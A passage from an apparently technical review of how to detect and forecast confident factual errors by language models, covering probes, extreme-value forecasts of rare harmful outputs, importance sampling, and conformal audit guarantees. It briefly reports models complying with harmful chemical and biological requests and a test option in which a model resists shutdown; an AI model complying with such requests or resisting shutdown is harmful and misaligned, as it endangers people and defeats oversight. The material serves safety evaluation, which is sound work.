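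Within PopQA, which errors were repeated depended more on the model than on the subject's popularity, which did not explain the pattern. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated an answer while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. For instance, LLaDA named *Bleak House* three times as Dickens's unfinished last novel, whereas Dream gave three different wrong titles. An auditor therefore cannot label a fact as prone to repeated errors for one model and reuse that label for every other model.

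A higher error rate can come with fewer uncaught errors. Darshan and colleagues also built a fuller detector for LLaDA, with 36 inputs, and allowed it to flag up to 30% of right answers. It caught 66% of errors on TriviaQA and 88% on PopQA. This left about 17 uncaught errors per 100 questions on TriviaQA and about 7 on PopQA, even though LLaDA's error rate was higher on PopQA. But ten of the inputs describe the question itself, and the researchers trained the detector on each question set separately. It may partly have learned which PopQA templates LLaDA usually fails on, which would be little help with questions in users' own words.

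### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact that it gets right under a different prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again after ordinary introductions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered the Arctic fox when first told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. Models got 3% to 14% of the selected questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction.

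The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts had certainty above the threshold. Such errors are a smaller share of all answers about known facts, because models get few of those facts wrong. If a model gets 10% of them wrong and 30% of those errors are high-certainty, 3% of its answers about known facts are high-certainty errors.

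Some errors will exceed any certainty threshold by chance, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same errors recurred under different introductions. On one set of questions, with certainty measured by semantic entropy, the overlap between high-certainty errors was 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random groups of errors of the same size. Chance therefore doesn't explain all the high-certainty errors, although most still depended on the introduction. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found similar levels of certainty in the errors of a 27-billion-parameter model.

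Models shared few of these errors. When two models could both recall the facts, both answered wrongly on only 9% to 16% of the questions that at least one got wrong. This favours using a second model to detect the errors, at least for facts it can recall.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how highly models ranked the first token of the true answer when they gave a wrong answer a probability of at least 95%. For Mistral 7B on PopQA, the median rank was 42nd, and in about 35% of cases that token was outside the top 100. On TriviaQA, fewer than 8.3% of cases were that far down. A detector that checks the model's other highly ranked tokens may therefore find the right answer to a common question, but it will often miss it when the fact is rare.

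### Detectors on unfamiliar questions

Nobody can label enough rare facts to train a probe for each kind, so a probe usually has to work on questions unlike those in its training data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that several detectors could not do this. They trained the detectors on RAGTruth, where a model has to summarize a text, answer questions about it or turn structured data into prose. On another set of questions about supplied texts, the detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.56.

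The detectors had probably learned to recognize the task instead of the errors. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses on the structured-data task, but in only about half on the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every response on the structured-data task, regardless of content, had an AUROC of 0.71. The published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

RAGTruth tests whether a model sticks to a text, which is different from recalling a fact. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that most measures of uncertainty worked moderately or very well on recall questions based on Wikipedia, and much less well on RAGTruth. A more relevant test is that of Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, who trained probes on TriviaQA and applied them unchanged to PopQA:

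| Model | Ordinary probe, TriviaQA → PopQA | Balanced probe, TriviaQA → PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.76 → 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.73 → 0.57 |

An ordinary probe can succeed on its own question set by using a shortcut, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be longer. For the balanced probe, the researchers added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was correct. Each answer was equally likely to get either word, so the answer's length alone couldn't show whether the word was correct. Balancing improved the PopQA results for two of the three models, but the results were still modest. PopQA's ambiguous questions also affect these scores, because the grading marked requests for clarification as wrong.

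A single threshold may also fail across subjects. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025), the best of three statistics computed from a model's internal state detected badly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92 in arithmetic and 0.75 for historical dates. When the researchers pooled these with a counting task, the best AUROC was 0.60, because a typical value in one subject was unusual in another. Comparing each answer with slightly altered versions of itself largely solved the problem, but every answer was a number, which is easy to alter.

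*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet check the names, dates and citations in long answers by searching the web, then trained probes on its verdicts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It did equally well on medical questions that were absent from its training data, and the probes also worked on text from other models. Training on long answers seems to matter. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower when tested on long ones, while probes trained only on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower when tested on short ones.

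The best probe caught about 70% of the invented details at a false alarm rate of 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use, because meaningfully reducing errors on short factual questions meant losing about half of the right answers.

Their labels are also a problem for rare facts, because the researchers counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found too little information to verify it. A correct date of birth that appears on no searchable page would count as an error, and a probe trained on these labels could learn to flag obscure details whether or not they are true. The probe might then look accurate on rare facts while mostly measuring obscurity.

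*SpanUQ* (2026) tested a detector on biographies sorted by the popularity of their subjects. For people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views a month, the AUROC was 0.937, less than two points below its score for more popular people. However, the test set was balanced so that each group had similar levels of uncertainty, which removes much of the difference between the groups. In the unbalanced training data, average uncertainty was three times as high for the least popular group as for the most popular. The reference scores measure uncertainty, so the result doesn't show that the detector would catch a confident error.

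### Larger models and reasoning

Tests on stronger models also show that repetition is poor evidence of truth, though mostly on questions that require reasoning. Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA Diamond question in at least 80% of 50 samples, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three models are now out of date. Multiple choice inflates agreement, because a model may pick an option for its position. Even guesses often match when there are only four options, whereas guesses at a date of birth are much less likely to match.

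*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports detection rates for GPT-5.1 on four sets of questions. Disagreement among samples caught only 5% to 18% of the model's errors. Comparing its direct answer with one built up from simpler sub-questions caught four to five times as many. On SimpleQA, by contrast, a check on just two answers had caught between a third and two-thirds of errors from models of similar age. The models, questions and procedures all differ, so the reason for the contrast is unclear, and a detection rate from one benchmark may not hold on another.

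Most leading models now reason before they answer, and this seems to make their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else about the models. Each model was tested on five sets of mathematics, science and general questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one set of mathematics problems, for example, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

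Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of questions that they got right in fewer than half of their attempts fell from 37% to 14% on average. The total number of repeated errors may therefore fall even as their share of the remaining errors rises. Switching reasoning on or off can also stop a detector from working. In Althoubi's tests, a high token probability was a sign of a right answer when a model had reasoning off and of a wrong answer when the same model had it on. Althoubi did not test recall of rare facts, where reasoning may help a model retrieve the right answer but may also lead it to the same wrong guess each time.

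## Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A small test can sometimes predict failures that never occur in it. Unseen-species estimates do this using the items that appear only once in a sample. Another approach, *extreme value theory*, extrapolates from how fast the worst cases in a sample get worse as the sample grows. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

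### Extending a line from the ten worst queries

A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times may comply on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues therefore give each query a continuous measure of risk, the probability p that a response to it contains a particular unwanted output. The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw 100 to 1,000 test queries from the same source as the later ones.
2. Find p for each query. If the unwanted output is a fixed sentence, the model's token probabilities give p directly, even if the sentence would not turn up in a million samples.
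3. Take the ten queries with the highest p and convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). For each score, note the share S of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where the slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line. One query in n should score above −(ln n + b)/a, and converting this score back gives p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If that trend continues, one query in 10,000 should have a p of at least 1%, and one in 100,000 a p of at least 10%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably never produce the output, but about one query in 100,000 should produce it in at least a tenth of attempts.

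Extreme value theory allows three families of tail, and the line is straight only for the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues justify choosing that family mainly by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, so the case for the method rests on how well its forecasts work.

### How far off the forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used small subsets to forecast the results for much larger ones. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

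| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The line was also less likely to give false reassurance, since it underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Larger tests reduced the average error from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

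The individual errors behind these averages vary widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. For the average error to be 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three on average. Someone who makes a single forecast can't tell which group it is in.

The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful information. Forecasts of the highest p had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that later queries would be no worse than the worst test query. Part of the improvement comes from the larger probabilities in this experiment, which leave less room for errors of several orders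 of magnitude.

### Finding a one-in-10,000 output with 500 samples

Repeated sampling takes many samples when the output is rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how many failures are missed by sampling only one response per request. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

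To reduce the number of samples, they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies more often, sample from this altered version, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful response counts in proportion to how likely it is from the original model compared with the altered one:

p ≈ average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability from original model / probability from altered model)

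Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response 20% of the time, and each such response is 2,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 responses are harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimated rate of harmful responses for the original model is therefore (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely produce no harmful responses.

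The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models. It also works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of bad output as the original. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes an alternative for cases where nobody can find an input that triggers the rare output. This alternative fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates how often the output would occur under that distribution.

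### From tested queries to new ones

Small changes in wording can change p greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated p for Llama 3.1 8B from about one in eight million to 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when many people ask for the same thing in different words.

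The researchers then used some of the reworded queries to predict the risk from the rest. Let F(τ) be the share of queries with p at or below a threshold τ. If n later queries are independent draws from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 99.9% of queries are at or below the threshold, the chance that 1,000 later queries all stay at or below it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one exceeds it is about 63%. This is the chance of meeting a risky query, not of getting a harmful response, since even a query with a p of 10% usually gets a harmless response.

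The formula is exact, but F must be estimated from a test. If one query in a test of 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the estimate of F is 99.9%, but the 95% confidence interval for the share above the threshold runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The chance that at least one of the next 1,000 queries exceeds it could then be anywhere from 2.5% to 99.6%. If no test query exceeds the threshold, the formula gives a risk of zero for any number of later queries. Getting a nonzero risk requires either an extrapolation, such as the line of Jones and colleagues, or an upper bound on the failure rate.

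Angell and colleagues estimated F from a random 30% of the 7,725 queries and predicted the risk for the other 70%. They describe the match as reliable and show it in a chart, but give no numerical error. The test was easy, partly because the held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the set used for the estimate, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast up to 900 times beyond their test. The random split also put rewordings of the same request on both sides. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of them fell in the 30% is about 1 in 7,500. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but it is almost no evidence about new subjects.

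### When the line points the wrong way

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the line-fitting method on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word in eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts of the highest probability among later prompts, based on 44 prompts, were too low for every model. At the number of later prompts where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size.

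A forecast is too low if the tail curves upwards beyond the test, or if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for each substance by giving one model one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more uniform than real prompts. Forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when the tail is straight, a line through the top ten scores tends to overestimate the worst case. The average forecast was too high for most of the other measures they tried on the same collection, such as the length of the reply.

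A good fit within the test is weak evidence that the line continues beyond it, and Jones and colleagues fit their line to only ten points. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) added noise to a model's input, which seemed to make its toxicity scores much more heavy-tailed. The test had 2,000 prompts, but the top 100 determined the result, and a standard check found nothing wrong with the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 30 times smaller and practically zero.

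Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the highest scores follow the line more closely. A version that barely changed the model's other behaviour cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. But the training requires scores for sets of prompts as large as those in the forecast, so it is mainly useful when someone has to make many forecasts of the same kind.

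### Applying the method to false answers

No published study appears to have used this method to forecast false answers. Angell and colleagues came close when they estimated how often two models would hallucinate on 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of a tree octopus that does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling on these questions, but they made no forecast for others. A language model without an answer key judged whether each response was invented, which is reasonable for a fictional octopus but would be unreliable for an obscure date of birth.

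For a question with a known answer, p could be the probability that the model gives a false answer without hedging, estimated by asking the model the question many times. The method would reduce the number of questions needed, but not the expertise needed to grade the answers to each one.

It is also unusually sensitive to grading errors, because only the ten highest scores count. Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key for 1,000 questions are wrong, about the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA. A model that always answers those 30 questions correctly will be marked wrong every time, so each question will get a p of 1, which has an infinite score. These questions could fill all ten top places, and then no line could be fitted. Grading errors can also hide real failures. If a judge makes the same factual error as the model, it will mark the wrong answer correct, and the question will get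 a p near zero and drop out of the top ten.

Even with a perfect answer key, the worst case is seldom the most useful quantity for rare facts. Models repeat many of their errors every time they are asked, so a test of 100 obscure questions will often contain several with a p close to 1. A forecast that the worst of 100,000 questions will also have a p close to 1 is correct but useless. An overseer needs the share of answers that are confidently wrong, which is the average p and can be estimated without extreme-value theory. If the average is 6% in a random sample of users' questions, about 6,000 of the next 100,000 answers will be confidently wrong.

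The method is better suited to a single falsehood that would be dangerous and that the model almost never states, such as a particular wrong dose of a medicine. A tester could write 1,000 versions of the question, calculate the probability of the wrong dose for each, and forecast the highest probability among 100,000 versions. Jones and colleagues ran a similar experiment on multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. They varied the instructions before each question, and their forecasts had an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Simhi and colleagues found that ordinary introductions can make a model wrong about a fact it knows, so varying the context would be a realistic test. But each forecast would cover only one falsehood, and the long tail contains far too many facts to test this way.

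A forecast across many facts needs test questions drawn from the same source as users' questions. A random sample would include rare facts in roughly the right proportion overall, but it could easily miss a particular kind. If one question in 1,000 concerns village records, a test of 500 has a 61% chance of including none, while users' next 100,000 questions would include about 100. If the model is much worse on village records than on anything else, a forecast based on a test without them would not reflect this.

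The closest test of extrapolation on factual errors is *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026), which forecast the severity of errors rather than their probability. Wang used a law from seismology that the number of earthquakes falls by a constant factor with each step up in magnitude. Language models scored the severity of errors by 21 open-weight models from 0 to 4. Wang fitted the law to errors on easy questions, then used it to forecast how many errors on hard questions would score 3 or more. The forecasts ranked the models only roughly, with a correlation of 0.44 between predicted and actual counts. They were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count for four models and too low for the other 17.

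The severity scores were imprecise, and a manual check found that about a third of the scores of 2 were too high. But the forecasts consistently erred in one direction, and Wang identified a plausible reason. Errors became rarer as severity increased, at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every severity level, and results from the easy questions could not be used to predict how many more. A forecast for rare facts based on a test of common ones could fail in the same way.

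## From a benchmark's detection rate to a bound for rare questions

A benchmark gives an error rate and a detection rate for its own questions. To get a figure for users' questions, an overseer can sort those questions into strata, find the rates in each stratum and add up the results:

uncaught errors = sum over all strata of w × c × m

Here w is the stratum's share of users' questions, c is the share of answers in the stratum that are confidently wrong, and m is the miss rate, the share of those errors that the detector fails to flag. For a single stratum, the formula is the earlier product e × u × (1 − d), with c in place of e × u. The rates in the worked examples below are invented.

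### When a benchmark's figure transfers

A benchmark's overall figure is the same sum, but with the benchmark's own mix of questions in place of w. Barring coincidence, it equals the figure for users only if the two mixes are the same or c × m is the same in every stratum.

Suppose a model is confidently wrong on 10% of questions about familiar subjects and 40% of questions about rare ones. Its detector flags 90% of the errors on familiar subjects and 50% of those on rare ones. Rare subjects make up 5% of the benchmark and 12% of users' questions.

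| Per 1,000 questions | Benchmark | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 115 | 136 |
| Errors flagged | 95.5 | 103.2 |
| Detection rate | 83% | 76% |
| Uncaught errors | 19.5 | 32.8 |

The detection rate falls by only seven points, but uncaught errors rise by two-thirds, because there are more errors and the detector misses a larger share of them.

A pooled score can be better than the score in every stratum. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested one published detector on Llama 2 7B, the detector's AUROC was 0.73 on three tasks pooled, but 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 on the tasks separately. It had probably learned to recognize the task, which doesn't help someone whose questions all belong to one task.

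### A worked bound

Suppose a company has a log of 10,000 questions, and 1,200 subjects appear in it exactly once, so about 12% of future questions will be on subjects that are not in the log. The finite-sample guarantee adds 5.1 points, which gives an upper limit of 17.1% with 95% confidence. On familiar subjects, 10% of answers are confidently wrong and the detector catches 90% of them, leaving 1%. The total then depends on what happens on unseen subjects:

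| Unseen subjects | Total if they are 12% of questions | Total if they are 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, half caught | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 40% wrong, none caught | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| All wrong, none caught | 12.9% | 17.9% |

Only the 17.9% bound needs no assumption about the model's answers on unseen subjects. It still assumes that the 1% for familiar subjects is right, that the logged questions are independent, and that users keep asking the same kinds of question. The 4.2% is much more useful, but it depends on two numbers that nobody has measured.

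A tighter statistical analysis of the log would lower the bound only a little. If we add twice the typical error to the Good–Turing estimate, instead of the guarantee's margin, the unseen share is at most 13.6% and the worst-case total is about 14.5%. Lowering the bound much further requires grading some answers.

### No failures in a small sample

Even when a small audit finds no uncaught errors, the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit on their probability. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. If the true probability is p, the chance of n operations without the complication is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to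 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Suppose an audit finds no uncaught errors in 3,000 questions on familiar subjects and none in 30 on rare ones. The upper limits on the error rates are 0.1% and 10%. Pooling all 3,030 questions gives a limit of 0.1%, but that applies only to users who ask about rare subjects 1% of the time. If rare subjects make up 12% of questions, the combined limit is 0.88 × 0.1% + 0.12 × 10%, or about 1.3%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% limit on rare subjects, which is the highest error rate reasonably consistent with finding no errors in 30 questions. The model's actual error rate on those subjects may be close to zero.

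Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. To keep the combined chance at 5%, the auditor can use 3.7/n instead of 3/n for each of the two strata. With more strata, the numerator must be larger.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If graders notice only half of the uncaught errors, the limit doubles to 6/n, so after 30 clean checks the rate could still be as high as about 20%.

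### Designing an audit

To estimate the rate of uncaught errors on unseen subjects, an auditor can grade a random sample of the 1,200 logged questions on subjects that appear once. Suppose 20% of the sampled answers are uncaught errors. The table combines the upper end of the 95% interval for that rate with an unseen share of 17.1%, and assumes that each answer takes half an hour to check.

| Questions graded | Upper limit on unseen subjects | Bound on the total | Hours of grading |
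|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.9% | 0 |
| 30 | 39% | 7.4% | 15 |
| 300 | 25% | 5.1% | 150 |
| 1,200 | 22% | 4.7% | 600 |

Thirty checks cut the bound by more than half, while going from 300 to 1,200 checks lowers it by only 0.4 points. By then, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the unseen share, and the auditor can reduce it with less effort by collecting a longer log than by adding more checks.

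An auditor who wants only the overall rate can instead grade a random sample of all the logged questions. The sample will contain new subjects in roughly the right proportion, so the auditor doesn't need to estimate the missing mass. With 1,000 questions and a true rate of 3.3%, the margin of error is about 1.1 percentage points.

Whether to oversample rare subjects depends on how long they take to grade. A standard rule makes the number of checks in each stratum proportional to

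w × √(q(1 − q)) / √t

where q is the stratum's rate of uncaught errors and t is the time per check. In this example, q is 1% for familiar subjects and 20% for unseen ones. If every check takes equally long, the rule assigns 35% of the checks to unseen subjects, about three times their share of use, and the margin shrinks from 1.1 to 0.8 points. But if a familiar answer takes two minutes to check and a rare one takes thirty, the rule assigns about 12%, the same as their share of use. Oversampling would then be a poor way to estimate the total, though it is still the only way to get a precise figure for rare subjects.

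An auditor who oversamples unseen subjects has to weight the results afterwards. If half of the audited questions are on unseen subjects, about 10.5% of the audited answers will be uncaught errors, compared with 3.3% of the answers users receive.

### When the graders make mistakes

Many audits use a language model as the grader because people are slow and expensive. A formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects for a grader's known error rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to such graders:

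true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks wrong, and f is the share of right answers that it marks wrong. Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. If 20% of answers on rare subjects are wrong, the grader marks 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%, or 22%, as wrong, and the formula corrects this to 20%. On familiar subjects, where the true error rate is 1%, the grader marks nearly 6% of answers wrong, and about 85% of those answers are right.

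To find s and f, someone has to grade a set of answers reliably and compare the results with the grader's. An auditor may choose familiar subjects for this because the right answers are easy to look up. Suppose the grader detects 90% of wrong answers on those subjects but only 60% on rare ones, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model. It will then mark 16% of the answers on rare subjects as wrong, and the formula, using the value of s measured on familiar subjects, will give an estimate of 13%, well below the true 20%.

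*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the error such a mismatch causes in the estimate grows in proportion to 1/(s − f). An error of one point in f moves the estimate by up to 1.2 points when s − f is 0.85, and by up to 3.3 points when s − f is 0.3. A weak grader is therefore a bad choice for rare facts even with a correction, and some of the reliable grading must include rare facts.

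### How an average guarantee can hide a bad stratum

*Conformal* methods use graded examples to set a detector's threshold so that the error rate stays within a chosen limit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply one to a system that samples several answers and abstains if too few of them match. They choose the lowest threshold at which

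(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

where n is the number of graded questions. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. The chance that it answers a new question wrongly is then at most 5% on average, as long as the new question comes from the same source as the graded ones.

The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, because the system then abstains more often. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time on 6% of questions, the system can meet a 5% limit only with a threshold at which it never answers.

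The limit doesn't restrict where the errors fall. If rare subjects make up 12% of questions, a system could answer about 42% of those questions wrongly and still meet a 5% limit, as long as it made no errors elsewhere. If they make up less than 5%, it could get every one wrong and still meet the limit.

The 5% is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong still meets the limit. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) instead aims to limit the share of the system's answers that are wrong, which is closer to what a user needs to know.

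Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this kind of concentration in practice. They had GPT-3.5 write short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, then removed doubtful claims with a conformal filter from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). The filter was supposed to leave no more than three false claims in 90% of biographies, but it was less reliable for people whose pages had fewer views. Only 1.5% of the biographies were of people whose pages had fewer than 100 views in a month, so the filter could have failed on all of them and still met its average target.

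The size of the problem is uncertain because a language model graded the claims against Wikipedia passages. It may have marked a true claim about an obscure person as false because the passages did not mention it.

### What guarantees by group require

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Cherian and colleagues adjusted the threshold to the popularity of the page. The filter then met its target at every level of popularity by keeping fewer claims about obscure people and more about famous ones.

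*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when users ask harder questions than those used to set the threshold. The experiment used multiple-choice science questions, with a limit of 10% on the share of answers given that were wrong. The questions used to set the threshold were one-third easy, one-third medium and one-third hard, but half of the test questions were hard. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded the limit in repeated trials.

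| Model | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 11% |

In these trials, a question counted as hard if the model had low confidence in its own answer, which might have biased the result. Salem and colleagues therefore repeated the test using another model's confidence to measure difficulty. The single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and the separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. All three models are small, and four-option questions differ from open questions about obscure facts, so the percentages will not carry over. But the cause is general, since a threshold that suits the average question is too lenient for hard ones.

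Guaranteeing a limit for each group separately requires enough graded examples in every group. Salem and colleagues found that 25 examples were too few to certify a 10% limit. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 3/25, or 12%, even if none of the 25 answers is wrong. Certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answers without an error for one group, or 44 per group for five groups that must all meet the limit at once. A 1% limit for a single group requires 299.

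The other drawback is that the model abstains more often. To certify all groups together, Salem and colleagues used a stricter method, under which Qwen3-4B answered 48% of questions instead of 85%. Only 1.8% of its answers were then wrong, far below the permitted 10%, so the method was more cautious than necessary. Grading mistakes can also increase abstention. When the researchers reversed 10% of the grades at random, the ordinary single-threshold method allowed answers to only 9% of questions. Random reversals make an accurate model look worse, so the method becomes more cautious. A grader that accepts the model's own falsehoods would make the method less cautious.

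The system must also recognize which group a question belongs to before answering. A program can check whether a subject is missing from a log, but identifying facts that are rare in training text is harder because few application developers can search that text. Groups may also overlap, as "obscure" and "medical" do. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) describes guarantees that hold within every such group and overall. But no method can guarantee the error rate for each individual question without strong assumptions. The error rate on village records, for example, could be much higher than the rate guaranteed for "rare subjects" as a whole.

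### Weighting errors by harm

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) describes a heart disease screening program whose average guarantee was weakest where mistakes matter most. The program was supposed to give a set of possible results that included the right one for 90% of people. It did so for 99% of people aged 18 to 39 but only 82% of those over 60, who have the highest risk. Separate thresholds brought every age group to 90%, but the program then referred 71% of the over-60s to a clinician, up from 59%.

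The rarest questions also may not be the ones where mistakes do the most harm. To account for harm, an overseer can multiply the number of uncaught errors in each stratum by the chance that nobody else corrects the mistake in time, and by the harm a mistake would do. In this invented example, harm is in arbitrary units and the counts are for 100,000 questions of all kinds.

| Subject | Questions | Uncaught errors | Nobody corrects | Cost of each | Total harm |
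|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure birthdays | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 1 | 2,000 |
| Doses of common medicines | 2,000 | 20 | 50% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Doses of rare medicines | 100 | 10 | 20% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Almost all the errors are about birthdays, but most of the harm comes from errors about common medicines. Errors about rare medicines do less harm only because we assume that a specialist reviews most of those prescriptions. If the specialists trusted the chatbot enough to stop checking, that harm would rise to 10,000. Strata should therefore reflect the harm an error could do and the chance that someone will check the answer later, as well as rarity. An auditor with time for only a few hundred checks would do better to use them on medicines than on birthdays.

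OpenAI's preprint says that a benchmark's penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. That is a good reason not to use one set of penalties for every model, but it applies less to a hospital or bank that oversees a single application and already has to decide which mistakes it can tolerate. Cherian and colleagues note that their method could also apply a stricter limit to high-stakes questions.

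### If retrieval and abstention shrink the tail

The calculation may exaggerate the importance of rare subjects for a system that can search the web and decline to answer. In the Head-to-Tail tests, abstention alone made GPT-4 wrong less often about obscure subjects than about famous ones. A system that looks up each unseen subject, and abstains when it finds nothing, might leave uncaught errors on only 2% of such questions. Those errors would add 0.24 percentage points to the total, compared with 0.88 from familiar subjects. An overseer would then do better to work on the familiar subjects.

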